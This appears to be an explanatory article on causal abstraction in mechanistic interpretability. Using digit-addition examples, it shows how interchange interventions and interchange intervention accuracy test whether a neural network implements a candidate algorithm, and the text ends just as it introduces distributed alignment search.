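# Testing whether a neural network implements an addition algorithm: causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

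## Digit sums, hidden representations and candidate algorithms

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a series of named steps, proposes a place inside the network for each step, then changes the values at those places to see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding the places when nobody knows them in advance. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover the procedure a trained network uses to reach its answers.

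Addition suits such tests because people already know several exact ways to add, so a researcher can write down some candidate algorithms. For most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) says that a mechanism proposed for such a task may therefore be genuine or "merely a plausible-looking artifact". A network that adds correctly might use one of the candidates, a mixture of them, or a method nobody has proposed.

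### Layers and hidden states

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The function works in layers: the first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the next turns that list into another list, and the last produces the answer. For the simplest kind of layer, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give the formula

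h′ = a(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming list, W a matrix of weights, b a list of offsets, and a some simple non-linear function that acts on each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden states.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, using one hidden layer of three units. The first and third units both equal x + y, and the second equals z. The output layer adds the first two units and gives the third a weight of zero. On the input 4, 5, 6, the hidden state is (9, 6, 9) and the output is 9 + 6 = 15.

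Language models are much larger, and each layer keeps a separate vector for every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in the text. "Hidden state" here means the vector at one layer and one token position. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers. A prompt such as "4+5+6=" has six tokens, so a single layer holds 4,608 numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

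### Algorithms as graphs, and the sum of three digits

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a description of the algorithm that exposes its intermediate results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables. Input nodes hold the inputs, output nodes hold the answer, and inner nodes hold the intermediate results. Each non-input node has a rule that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it. Running the algorithm means computing these values in order. The graph counts as an algorithm for a task only if its output is correct on every input. It is also a causal model, because the same rules determine what the later values would be if someone set an inner node to a different value.

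The first of three tasks that recur in this literature is adding three single digits. Geiger and colleagues use it as their running example, with digits from 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The digits can be added in any order, but a person would probably add the first two, x and y, and then the third, z. The graph for this algorithm has one inner variable, s = x + y, which ranges from 0 to 18, and an output, s + z, which ranges from 0 to 27.

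| Algorithm | Inner variable | Value on 4, 5, 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + z | s = x + y | 9 | s + z = 15 |
| x + (y + z) | s = y + z | 11 | x + s = 15 |
| (x + z) + y | s = x + z | 10 | s + y = 15 |
| Single-step total | s = x + y + z | 15 | s = 15 |

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed these four graphs as hypotheses about a real network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, but they did not know how it computed the sums.

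Of the four graphs, only the single-step total specifies no order of operations. It can hardly be wrong about a network that gives the right total, because the network must produce that total somehow. Pîslar and colleagues make the general point that a graph without internal structure is trivially faithful to the network, and that each added piece of structure is another chance of error. The three graphs with a partial sum are worth testing because they could turn out false.

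They also note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. For example, a graph could compute x + y, add 7, subtract 7 and then add z. A list of candidates is therefore never complete, and even if the evidence favours one candidate over the others, the network may implement an algorithm that isn't on the list.

### Two-digit numbers and the carry

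The second task is to add two two-digit numbers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, include it among their test problems, and their hypothesis about how a language model might solve it is the column method that children learn at school. Write the first number as a₁a₀ and the second as b₁b₀, with the tens digit in front. The graph then has three inner variables:

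- the ones sum, o = a₀ + b₀
- the tens sum, t = a₁ + b₁
- the carry, c, which is 1 if o is greater than 9 and 0 otherwise

The output is t + c followed by the last digit of o. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with 27 + 64. The ones sum o is 11, so the carry c is 1 and the last digit is 1. The tens sum t is 8, and adding the carry gives 9, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the ones sum is 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.

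The simplest alternative is a memorised table, whose graph runs directly from the four digits to the answer with no intermediate variables. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-billion-parameter language model that Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied, could plausibly memorise all the sums. Other methods may use intermediate results but no carry. For example, someone adding in their head may turn 27 + 64 into 30 + 64 − 3, where the intermediate results are 94 and 3.

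Algorithms that use carries can process the digits in different orders. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* studies small networks that add numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and proposes an algorithm for them that works from left to right. The algorithm computes a carry for each column separately, then combines these into carries that take account of several columns. The combination matters for a sum like 555 + 445, where the tens column adds up to 9 and passes on a carry only because it receives one from the ones column.

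### Two handwritten digits

In the third task, MNIST-Addition, the network receives two images of single handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and must output their sum. Manhaeve and colleagues used this task to test a system called DeepProbLog. The training labels give only the sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 come with the label 8, and no label identifies the first picture as a 3.

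One candidate graph has two inner variables, the digit d₁ in the first image and the digit d₂ in the second, and outputs d₁ + d₂. The other goes directly from the pair of images to one of the 19 possible sums, 0 to 18. Manhaeve and colleagues built both. DeepProbLog follows the first graph by design, combining a network that recognises single digits with a hand-written logical rule that adds them. They compared it with an ordinary image classifier that had to sort pairs of images into the 19 sums without either component.

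With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 97.2% accuracy on the test set and the ordinary classifier reached 93.5%. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2% and 23.6%. Manhaeve and colleagues explain the gap by the number of cases each must learn: DeepProbLog has to learn ten digits, while the classifier has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. This is decent evidence that adding digit by digit is easier to learn when that method is built into the system. It does not show how the ordinary classifier reached 93.5%. The classifier may have learned the combinations more or less one at a time, or it may have learned to recognise the two digits separately somewhere in its middle layers, since nothing in its design prevents that.

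The labels do not determine what DeepProbLog's digit reader has learned either. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) treats the two digits as concepts that are unobserved during training. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, so a network may learn the wrong digits and still get the sums right.

### What accuracy leaves open

An algorithm for a task, by definition, gives the correct answer on every input, so any two algorithms for the same task give the same answers, even if their inner variables differ. The four graphs for three digits return the same total on all 1,000 inputs, and column addition gives the same answers as a complete addition table. Asking a perfectly accurate network more addition questions therefore can't show which graph describes it.

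Researchers usually start from networks that already do the task well. Mueller and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model can perform the task. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.96 on their addition prompts, while GPT-2 small, without further training, scored 0.00. Sutter, Yao and colleagues measured 99.1% for the Llama model on their own two-digit problems. But the closer a network comes to perfect accuracy, the less its answers help distinguish between candidate algorithms.

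A network's successes and errors can both provide evidence about how it adds. Success on held-out sums, which the researcher kept out of the training data, rules out a lookup table containing only the training examples. Errors can also cluster. The early models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* failed on long cascades of carries, which at least suggests that carries had something to do with how they worked. Adding more such cases to the training data fixed this, and many of the resulting networks exceed 99.999% accuracy, which leaves few errors to provide evidence.

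*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) quantifies this difficulty in a related task with MNIST digits. Each image shows three digits in red or green ink, and an observer sees the network's answers only on images where the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. On these images, a network that responds to colour can behave identically to one that responds to size. The paper proves that, however many answers the observer records and whichever causal graph they report, some network consistent with all those answers will disagree with that graph on at least 36% of interventions that overwrite an internal value, averaged over the observed images.

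Addition is harder in one respect. Seeing a large digit in green ink would help an observer tell colour from size, if that were allowed. But (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) give the same answer for any three digits, so no example can distinguish them by its answer.

### Reading a value from a hidden state

If a network's answers can't show which algorithm it uses, researchers can examine its hidden states. One way is to train a probe, a separate classifier that reads a value, such as the tens digit of a sum, from those states. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports results from probes for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of sums in a language model. Their accuracy rises from the middle layers onward and levels off at a high value after about the 28th layer, while random guessing would score 0.10. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the digits, but the network may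 never use it.

Geiger and colleagues prove this last point with a second hand-built network. Like their first, it takes three digits and has three hidden units. The units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output layer copies the second unit and ignores the other two. On 4, 5, 6 the hidden state is (9, 15, 6) and the output is 15. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first unit, and another recovers z from the third, so the network appears to use the algorithm (x + y) + z, but neither of these units affects the output.

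The two small networks give the same output on all 1,000 inputs, and in both of them a probe can recover x + y from the first unit. But if we replace the 9 in that unit with a 0, the first network's output drops from 15 to 6, while the second's stays at 15. With three hidden units, we can read the weights to see why. This is impractical in a network with 768 numbers at every position in each of twelve layers, so we need experimental evidence that one of these graphs, rather than a rival that gives the same sums, describes the network's computation.

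## Interchange interventions and what it means to implement an algorithm

Overwriting a unit with 0 shows whether the unit affects the output, but not what it represents. We learn more by replacing its value with the one it takes on another input, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm is (x + y) + z and a unit represents x + y. If we copy the unit's value on the input 4, 5, 6 into a run on another input, it should act as a 9, and the network should output 9 + z, where z is the third number of that other input. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used interchange interventions in 2020 on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues turned the method into a general test of whether a network implements an algorithm.

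### The same swap in the algorithm and in the network

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The base is the input being processed, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. In the algorithm, we run the source to find its value of s, then run the base with s set to that value. Call the algorithm A, the base b = (x, y, z) and the source b′ = (x′, y′, z′). For s = x + y, the output is then

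A[s ← b′](b) = x′ + y′ + z

Geiger and colleagues use (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Without a swap, the algorithm returns 6 on the base. With s set to its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. A network that ignored the swap would output 6, and one that just summed the source would output 15, so neither would match the algorithm's 12.

In the network, N, we pick a location L where we think s is stored. We run the source and save the hidden value at L. Then we run the base, overwrite L with the saved value, and let the later layers carry on as usual. If N[L ← b′](b) stands for the resulting output, the network passes on this pair of inputs when

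N[L ← b′](b) = A[s ← b′](b)

so here it has to output 12. Nobody needs to know how the network writes the number 9. In GPT-2 small the saved value could be a list of 768 numbers with no visible relation to 9, but the source run supplies it ready-made.

The hand-built network adds h₁ = x + y to h₂ = z and ignores h₃ = x + y. Its hidden state is (3, 3, 3) on the base and (9, 6, 9) on the source. Copying h₁ from the source to the base gives (9, 3, 3) and an output of 12, so the network passes with L = h₁. Copying h₃ instead gives (3, 3, 9) and the output stays at 6, so the network fails with L = h₃.

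### Every pair of inputs and every variable

A single output of 12 is weak evidence because all three ways of grouping the digits give 12. This happens because each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching digit of (1, 2, 3). A less regular source, such as (7, 5, 0), gives a different output for each grouping. The table lists the outputs for both sources, with (1, 2, 3) as the base.

| Algorithm | Value copied from the source | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (7, 5, 0) |
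|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + z | x′ + y′ | 12 | 15 |
| x + (y + z) | y′ + z′ | 12 | 6 |
| (x + z) + y | x′ + z′ | 12 | 9 |
| Single-step total | x′ + y′ + z′ | 15 | 12 |

With the source (7, 5, 0), copying h₁ gives 12 + 3 = 15, which matches only the first row. Without a swap, all four algorithms return 6 on this base, so the intervention distinguishes hypotheses that can't be told apart by asking addition questions.

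Some pairs can't distinguish a unit that stores x + y from one that has no effect on the output. If the source is (2, 1, 9), its value of x + y is 3, the same as the base's, so the output should stay at 6 with either unit. Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrate their experiments on pairs where the swap should change the answer.

The full test requires the equality to hold for every base and every source. The 1,000 inputs make a million ordered pairs to check for s. In 1,000 of these pairs, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the equality only requires the network to give the algorithm's answer. A network that passes the full test therefore gives the correct answer on every input.

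The test must also cover every variable. The graph in the 2021 paper has a second inner variable, w, which copies z. With w set from the source, the algorithm returns 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. Copying h₂ from the source run into the network gives a hidden state of (3, 6, 3) and the same output, 3 + 6 = 9. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, which is what it means in this literature for a network to "implement" an algorithm.

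Under the definition, a network implements an algorithm if at least one choice of locations works. Failing at h₃ doesn't count against the algorithm, since h₁ passes. Showing that a network does not implement an algorithm requires ruling out every location the definition permits.

### A perfect probe on a unit that fails

The other hand-built network outputs h₂ = x + y + z. It doesn't use h₁ = x + y or h₃ = z, although a probe can decode both perfectly. Its hidden state is (3, 6, 3) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 15, 6) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Copying h₁ from the source to the base gives (9, 6, 3). The output stays at 6, but the algorithm (x + y) + z requires 9 + 3 = 12, so the network fails the test.

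It also fails at every other location, as long as a location has to consist of whole units. The output should be 12, but swapping a location that leaves out h₂ has no effect, so the output stays at 6, and swapping one that includes h₂ copies the source's total, so the output is 15. The single-step total does pass with h₂ as its location. This agrees with the weights, which show that the network adds all three digits at once.

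Swapping h₁ still succeeds when the base and the source have the same x + y, because then neither the algorithm's output nor the network's changes. This is true of 67,000 of the million pairs, so a unit that does nothing scores 6.7%.

Probe and swap results differ in the same way in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and looked for an intermediate result, the relation between the objects of the two sentences. Probes detected this relation at nearly all the positions they examined, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a small number of them.

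### Content and causal role

When a location passes the swap test for s on every pair, we learn what information it carries. The value saved from any of the 100 inputs with x + y = 9, such as (4, 5, 6) or (3, 6, 0), acts as a 9 in every base. In a large network these 100 values could all be different lists of numbers, but the later layers must give the same answer whichever one is swapped into a given base. Swaps therefore identify what a hidden state carries by its effects on the output, rather than by correlation as a probe does.

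A pass also shows how the network uses the information. The network combines x and y at L, then combines the result with z to give the answer. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with attribution methods, which give each unit one number for how much it contributes to an output. They describe a small network that adds four digits. One unit holds the sum of the first pair, another the sum of the second, and the output adds the two. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both units equal 7. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives each a score of 7, which is correct but doesn't show that the units hold the sums of different pairs.

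A swap does show it when the source is (1, 1, 5, 2), where only the first pair of digits has changed. Copying the first pair's unit from the source changes the output from 14 to 2 + 7 = 9, while copying the other unit leaves it at 14.

### Connections that the algorithm leaves out

In the graph for (x + y) + z, no arrow runs from z to s. But in most neural networks, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, so z will usually affect L. Geiger and colleagues allow L to depend on z, and even to correlate with it, provided that the information about z at L has no effect on the output.

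For example, a network could compute h₁ = x + y + 0.01z and h₂ = z, then output h₁ + h₂ rounded to the nearest whole number. On (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 9.06. Copying this value into the base run on (1, 2, 3) gives 9.06 + 3 = 12.06, which rounds to 12. The digit z never adds more than 0.09 to h₁, so rounding always removes it and the network passes on every pair of inputs. A probe could still read z from the decimals of h₁. The algorithm is a true but simplified description of this network, since it leaves out the connection from z to h₁, which never changes the answer.

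Other connections do affect the output and make the swap fail. Suppose h₁ and h₃ both hold x + y, and the output layer averages them and adds z. Copying only h₁ from the source gives an average of 6 and an output of 9, not 12, because h₃ still contributes half of the old value. Copying both units gives 12. A location may therefore need to be a group of units. In trained networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information, and distributed alignment search addresses this problem.

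### The general definition

The underlying idea is older than its use on neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017 to define when two causal models, one more detailed than the other, are consistent descriptions of the same system. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added constructive abstraction, a stricter condition in which each variable of the simpler model corresponds to its own cluster of variables in the detailed one. They gave examples of exact transformations that do not meet this condition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of such clusters back at least to work by Simon and Ando in 1961, and gives a general form of the definition for neural networks.

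Their definition starts from an alignment, which divides the network's units into groups that don't overlap. Each variable of the algorithm gets one group, and any remaining units go into a leftover group. Each variable also gets a translation from the values of its group to the values of the variable, and every value of the variable must be the translation of something. Together these translations turn a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this combined translation τ. A matching translation, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

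τ(state of N under i) = state of A under ω(i)

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. For example, let i be the intervention that sets h₁ to 9 in the network that adds x + y to z, and let the input be 1, 2, 3. Running the network then gives h₁ = 9, h₂ = 3 and an output of 12, which translate to s = 9, w = 3 and a total of 12. Setting s to 9 in the algorithm and running it on the same input gives the same three values.

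Rubenstein and colleagues gave the condition in much the same form, but they required only that some translation of interventions exist, while the later definition specifies a particular one. In the 2023 preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wrote that they consider this difference inessential. How much freedom to allow in the translations is a harder question, which also arises in philosophical accounts of implementation.

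The 2025 paper also shows that any alignment breaks down into three simple operations, and the hand-built network illustrates them well. It receives each digit as a list of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 1. To turn the network into the algorithm, we do the following:

- ignore the units in the leftover group, here h₃
- merge each group of units into one variable, so that ten input numbers become one digit variable
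- merge values that mean the same thing, as we would with 9.00, 9.01 and 9.06 in the network that rounds

The general equation is more demanding than a comparison of outputs, partly because it applies to all the variables. This matters when one inner variable depends on another, as the carry c depends on the ones sum o in column addition. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, copying o from the source into the base changes the ones sum from 11 to 9, so the carry should become 0 and the answer should change from 91 to 89. The general equation requires the network to output 89 and the carry's location to hold a value that translates to 0. Comparing outputs checks only the first requirement.

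The equation also covers interventions on several variables at once, and testing each variable separately may not be enough. In the main text of the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues test s and w separately and treat that as sufficient. Suppose a contrived network keeps spare copies of x + y and z, and adds 1 to its answer if both h₁ and h₂ differ from their copies. It gets every ordinary sum right and passes every swap of a single variable. But if we copy both h₁ and h₂ from (4, 5, 6), it outputs 16 instead of 15.

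The worked example in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper includes joint swaps. Their hand-built network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs. A joint swap uses one base and two sources, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations, and their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The same check for adding three digits would take a billion runs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

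### Using only values that real inputs produce

A hidden unit can hold any real number, but only a few of these values occur when the network runs normally. In the network that adds x + y to z, h₁ is always a whole number from 0 to 18. Should the definition also cover what happens if someone sets h₁ to 8.4?

Beckers and Halpern required a translation for every possible setting, so 8.4 would have to stand for some value of s. Rounding, which seems natural, can give inconsistent results. If h₁ is 8.4 and h₂ is 3.4, the network outputs 11.8, which rounds to 12, while the algorithm adds 8 and 3 and gets 11. Under this translation, a network built to compute (x + y) + z would fail because of values it never produces.

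Geiger and colleagues avoid this by letting the translation be undefined for some values. They build it from ordinary runs by mapping a location's value on each input to the variable's value on the same input. This can fail if two inputs give the same hidden value but different values of the variable. Suppose we try to match s = x + y with the unit that holds x + y + z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) both put 6 in that unit, but s is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. No consistent translation exists, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

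Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the resulting notion input-restricted abstraction. They describe it as a weakened form of the original definition, and the one practitioners typically use. It allows an intervention only if the new value comes from a run on a real input or from a run that contained a permitted swap. Interchange interventions meet this condition because they take every new value from a source.

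Because of this restriction, the test supports no claims about other hidden values. A second version of the network could be identical except that it outputs 0 whenever h₁ is anything but a whole number from 0 to 18. Both versions would pass every interchange intervention, but they would behave very differently if someone set h₁ to 8.4, or doubled a value of 12 to strengthen its effect. This matters most for large networks, where averaging or amplifying hidden states may create values that no input produces.

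The result also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. With all 1,000 inputs, every value of s from 0 to 18 occurs in some source. If the researcher uses only digits up to 4, s never exceeds 8, and a network that fails for larger values of s would still pass. For two-digit numbers, if none of the sums has a carry, c is 0 in every source, so no swap could show whether the network uses a carry.

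## Interchange intervention accuracy as a measure of degree

Under the exact definition, one failed swap among the million pairs of inputs rules out a location for x + y. Trained networks seldom meet this standard, which also requires them to answer every question correctly. The best network in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study judged only 88% of its sentence pairs correctly. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call perfect matches unlikely for networks trained on complex real-world tasks.

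Researchers therefore report how often the network and the algorithm agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source b′,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N[L ← b′](b) = A[s ← b′](b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs in D, |D| is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Pîslar and colleagues give an example with the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7). The base's total is 14. The source's x + y is 12, so after the swap the network should output 12 + 8 = 20. The pair adds 1 to the sum if the network outputs 20 and 0 if it outputs anything else, even a close number like 19.

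This scoring does not count partial effects. In the network that averages two copies of x + y, replacing one copy with its value from the source input moves the output halfway to the required value. The unit holding that copy scores 6.7%, the same as a unit with no effect.

When D is a sample, even a perfect score doesn't show that every pair would pass. If 1,000 random pairs all pass, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 of the million pairs.

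### Approximate abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper treats IIA as one of many possible scores for approximate abstraction. To turn the exact definition into a score, a researcher chooses a function Sim that compares the network's translated state with the algorithm's, a probability distribution P over the interventions, and a statistic S, such as the mean, that summarises the results:

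S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(state of N under i), state of A under ω(i) )

The researcher can also set a cutoff η and call the algorithm an η-approximate abstraction if the score is above η. For IIA, Sim compares only the outputs, not the inner variables. It is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean of these values.

The paper illustrates the general formula by comparing ordinary addition with a coarse model that rounds each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding. For 27 + 64, the coarse model adds 20 and 60 to get 80, while the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90. For 18 + 11, the coarse model's answer and the rounded true sum are both 20. The coarse model is 10 too low whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. With the absolute difference as Sim and the mean as S, the result is 4.5.

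Other measures give very different numbers for the same two models. They agree exactly on 55% of inputs, and their largest difference is 10. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest difference. This suits someone who needs a guarantee for every input, but a single bad case determines the result. Rare failures have less effect on a mean, but its value depends on P, that is, on which pairs the researcher tests and how often.

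### What a location scores by doing nothing

The 6.7% that an unused unit scores for x + y is a baseline, and it depends on the variable. Suppose, for illustration, that every digit is equally likely and the network always adds correctly. A carry has only two values, and it is 1 for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so two random inputs agree on it with probability

0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

A location that has no effect on the output therefore scores 50.5% when we test it for the carry. If we use only pairs with different carries, it scores 0%, because changing the carry always changes the answer. The table gives the scores for several kinds of location.

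| Variable tested | What the location really holds | IIA, all pairs | IIA, only pairs that differ in the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x + y | 100% | 100% |
| x + y | nothing the network uses | 6.7% | 0% |
| x + y | y + z | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| x + y | x + y + z | 10% | 10% |
| carry | nothing the network uses | 50.5% | 0% |
| carry | the ones sum | 10% | 6.7% |

An IIA of 80% therefore means different things for the two variables. If all the failures come from pairs where the variable differs, the success rate on those pairs is

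(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score for doing nothing. This gives 79% for x + y but only 60% for the carry.

The location in the last row of the table holds the ones sum, which determines the carry, yet it scores far below a location that does nothing. Copying only the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Copying the whole ones sum also replaces the last digit and gives 89. The swap gives the expected answer only when the two sums end in the same digit, which is true of one pair in ten. A low IIA therefore doesn't show that a location is irrelevant, because the location may hold more information than the variable being tested.

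How to interpret a score also depends on the number of possible answers. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, and balanced their data between the two answers. Guessing would score 0.50, and most of their scores in the network's third layer were close to that. For x + y, which has more possible answers, 0.50 would be far better than guessing, though well short of a match with the algorithm.

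They suggest ranking algorithms that score imperfectly, treating the one with the higher IIA as the better approximation. This is reasonable when comparing x + y with y + z, whose baselines are equal, but misleading when comparing x + y with the carry. Ranking also favours algorithms that specify very little of the computation. In the GPT-2 small model that Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned, the algorithm that computes the total in a single step scored 100% at every layer, because it passes at any location that contains everything the later layers need. Untrained networks provide another baseline, since a flexible enough search for locations can raise their scores too.

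### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if the swap changes the algorithm's own output:

A[s ← b′](b) ≠ A(b)

Impactful pairs remove the credit for doing nothing, but they may not separate one algorithm from another. With the base (1, 2, 3), the source (4, 5, 6) is impactful for all three partial sums, yet all of them predict 12. The source (7, 5, 0) separates them but is not impactful for y + z. The source (5, 1, 9) avoids both problems:

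- swapping x + y gives 6 + 3 = 9
- swapping y + z gives 1 + 10 = 11
- swapping x + z gives 14 + 2 = 16
- swapping the single-step total gives 15

Two partial sums give the same prediction when the two digits they don't share change by the same amount from base to source. For x + y and y + z, for example, these digits are x and z. With digits from 0 to 9, all three partial sums give different predictions on 80.9% of the million base-source pairs and the same prediction on only 0.5%, so a random sample will usually distinguish them. The carry is harder to test this way because the base and source have the same carry in about half of randomly sampled pairs.

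Pairs that share the variable's value should still be kept, because they test whether the location has effects other than the intended one. The source (2, 1, 9) has the same x + y as the base, so the answer should stay at 6, but swapping a location that holds x + y + z would change it to 12. Similarly, 28 + 17 and 27 + 64 both have a carry of 1, so swapping the carry from the first into the second should leave the answer at 91, while swapping a location that holds the ones sum would change it to 95. Since pairs that differ in the variable test whether the location has the intended effect, reporting a separate score for each kind of pair is more informative than mixing them in whatever proportion the sample happens to have.

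### What an average hides

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% would mean that the algorithm is a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one. The average alone isn't enough to tell, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same number.

Two imaginary networks add three digits, and both have an IIA of about 80% for x + y. In the first, every swap among 894 of the 1,000 inputs works, and every swap between different inputs fails if it involves any of the other 106. The successes make up 894², or about 799,000, of the million pairs. The algorithm describes this network perfectly on most inputs, but the network does something else on the rest. In the second network, each swap between different inputs has a 20% chance of failing, whatever the inputs are, so the algorithm doesn't hold on any large group of inputs.

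The score that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 distinguishes these cases. They sampled 1,000 inputs, tested all one million ordered pairs, and linked two inputs if the swap worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every two inputs were linked. This group would have 894 members in the first imaginary network but only about 20 in the second.

They also required the group to contain at least one impactful pair. Without this condition, a location that does nothing would match the carry perfectly on the 55% of inputs that have no carry.

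Pîslar and colleagues consider this score too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a group. In the second imaginary network, for example, 80% of swaps succeed, but the largest group covers 2% of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues keep the graph but give each link a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the swap works in neither direction, one or both. The average weight is the IIA, and the individual weights show where swaps fail.

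They illustrate this with sums of three numbers, each 1 or 2, which gives eight inputs and 28 possible links. In their drawing, (2, 2, 1) has no links, which they take as a sign that another algorithm probably fits that input better. If the other seven inputs were all linked to each other, the IIA would be 21/28, or 75%, and every failure would involve (2, 2, 1). Pîslar and colleagues use such patterns to assign different inputs to different algorithms.

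### Task accuracy, probes and deletion

IIA equals ordinary task accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. With different inputs, the two can diverge. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a small network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It answers all four possible inputs correctly. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ stores p. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the swap should make both inputs 1, so the answer should become "true". The network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and answers "false".

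This is the only failure among the 16 ordered pairs, so the IIA is 94%. But only four of the pairs are impactful, so a location that has no effect on the output would still score 75%. Interventions on h₁ succeed on three of the four impactful pairs.

A network's errors on the task can also lower IIA, even when the proposed location is right. Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by testing only inputs that the network answered correctly. The networks in the 2023 experiments were perfectly accurate before the tests began.

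Probe accuracy and IIA can differ by 100 percentage points. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from the unused unit, but that unit's IIA on impactful pairs is 0%. Researchers sometimes correct for a powerful probe by subtracting its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Geiger and colleagues did this for their BERT probes in 2021, and their results did not change qualitatively. The correction accounts for what the probe itself can learn, but the corrected score still measures correlation.

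A simple probe may also fail to decode a value that the later layers use. An interchange intervention could still succeed because it copies the value without decoding it.

Deleting a component, for example by setting it to zero, measures a causal effect, but like attribution it gives only the size of the effect. In the network that adds four digits in two pairs, deleting either unit reduces the output from 14 to 7 when the input is 3, 4, 5, 2. IIA distinguishes the two units. Over all pairs of inputs, the first unit has an IIA of 100% when we test it for the sum of the first two digits and 4.8% for the sum of the last two.

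## Distributed alignment search: finding a variable spread over many neurons

So far, every interchange intervention has targeted one neuron (a single hidden unit) or a group of whole neurons. But a trained network may spread x + y over hundreds of neurons that also represent other values. Smolensky described such distributed representations in 1986, and Geiger and colleagues built on his idea in 2023 with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS searches for directions in a hidden state instead of neurons, using gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps that is used to train networks.

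### Why a search among whole neurons can fail

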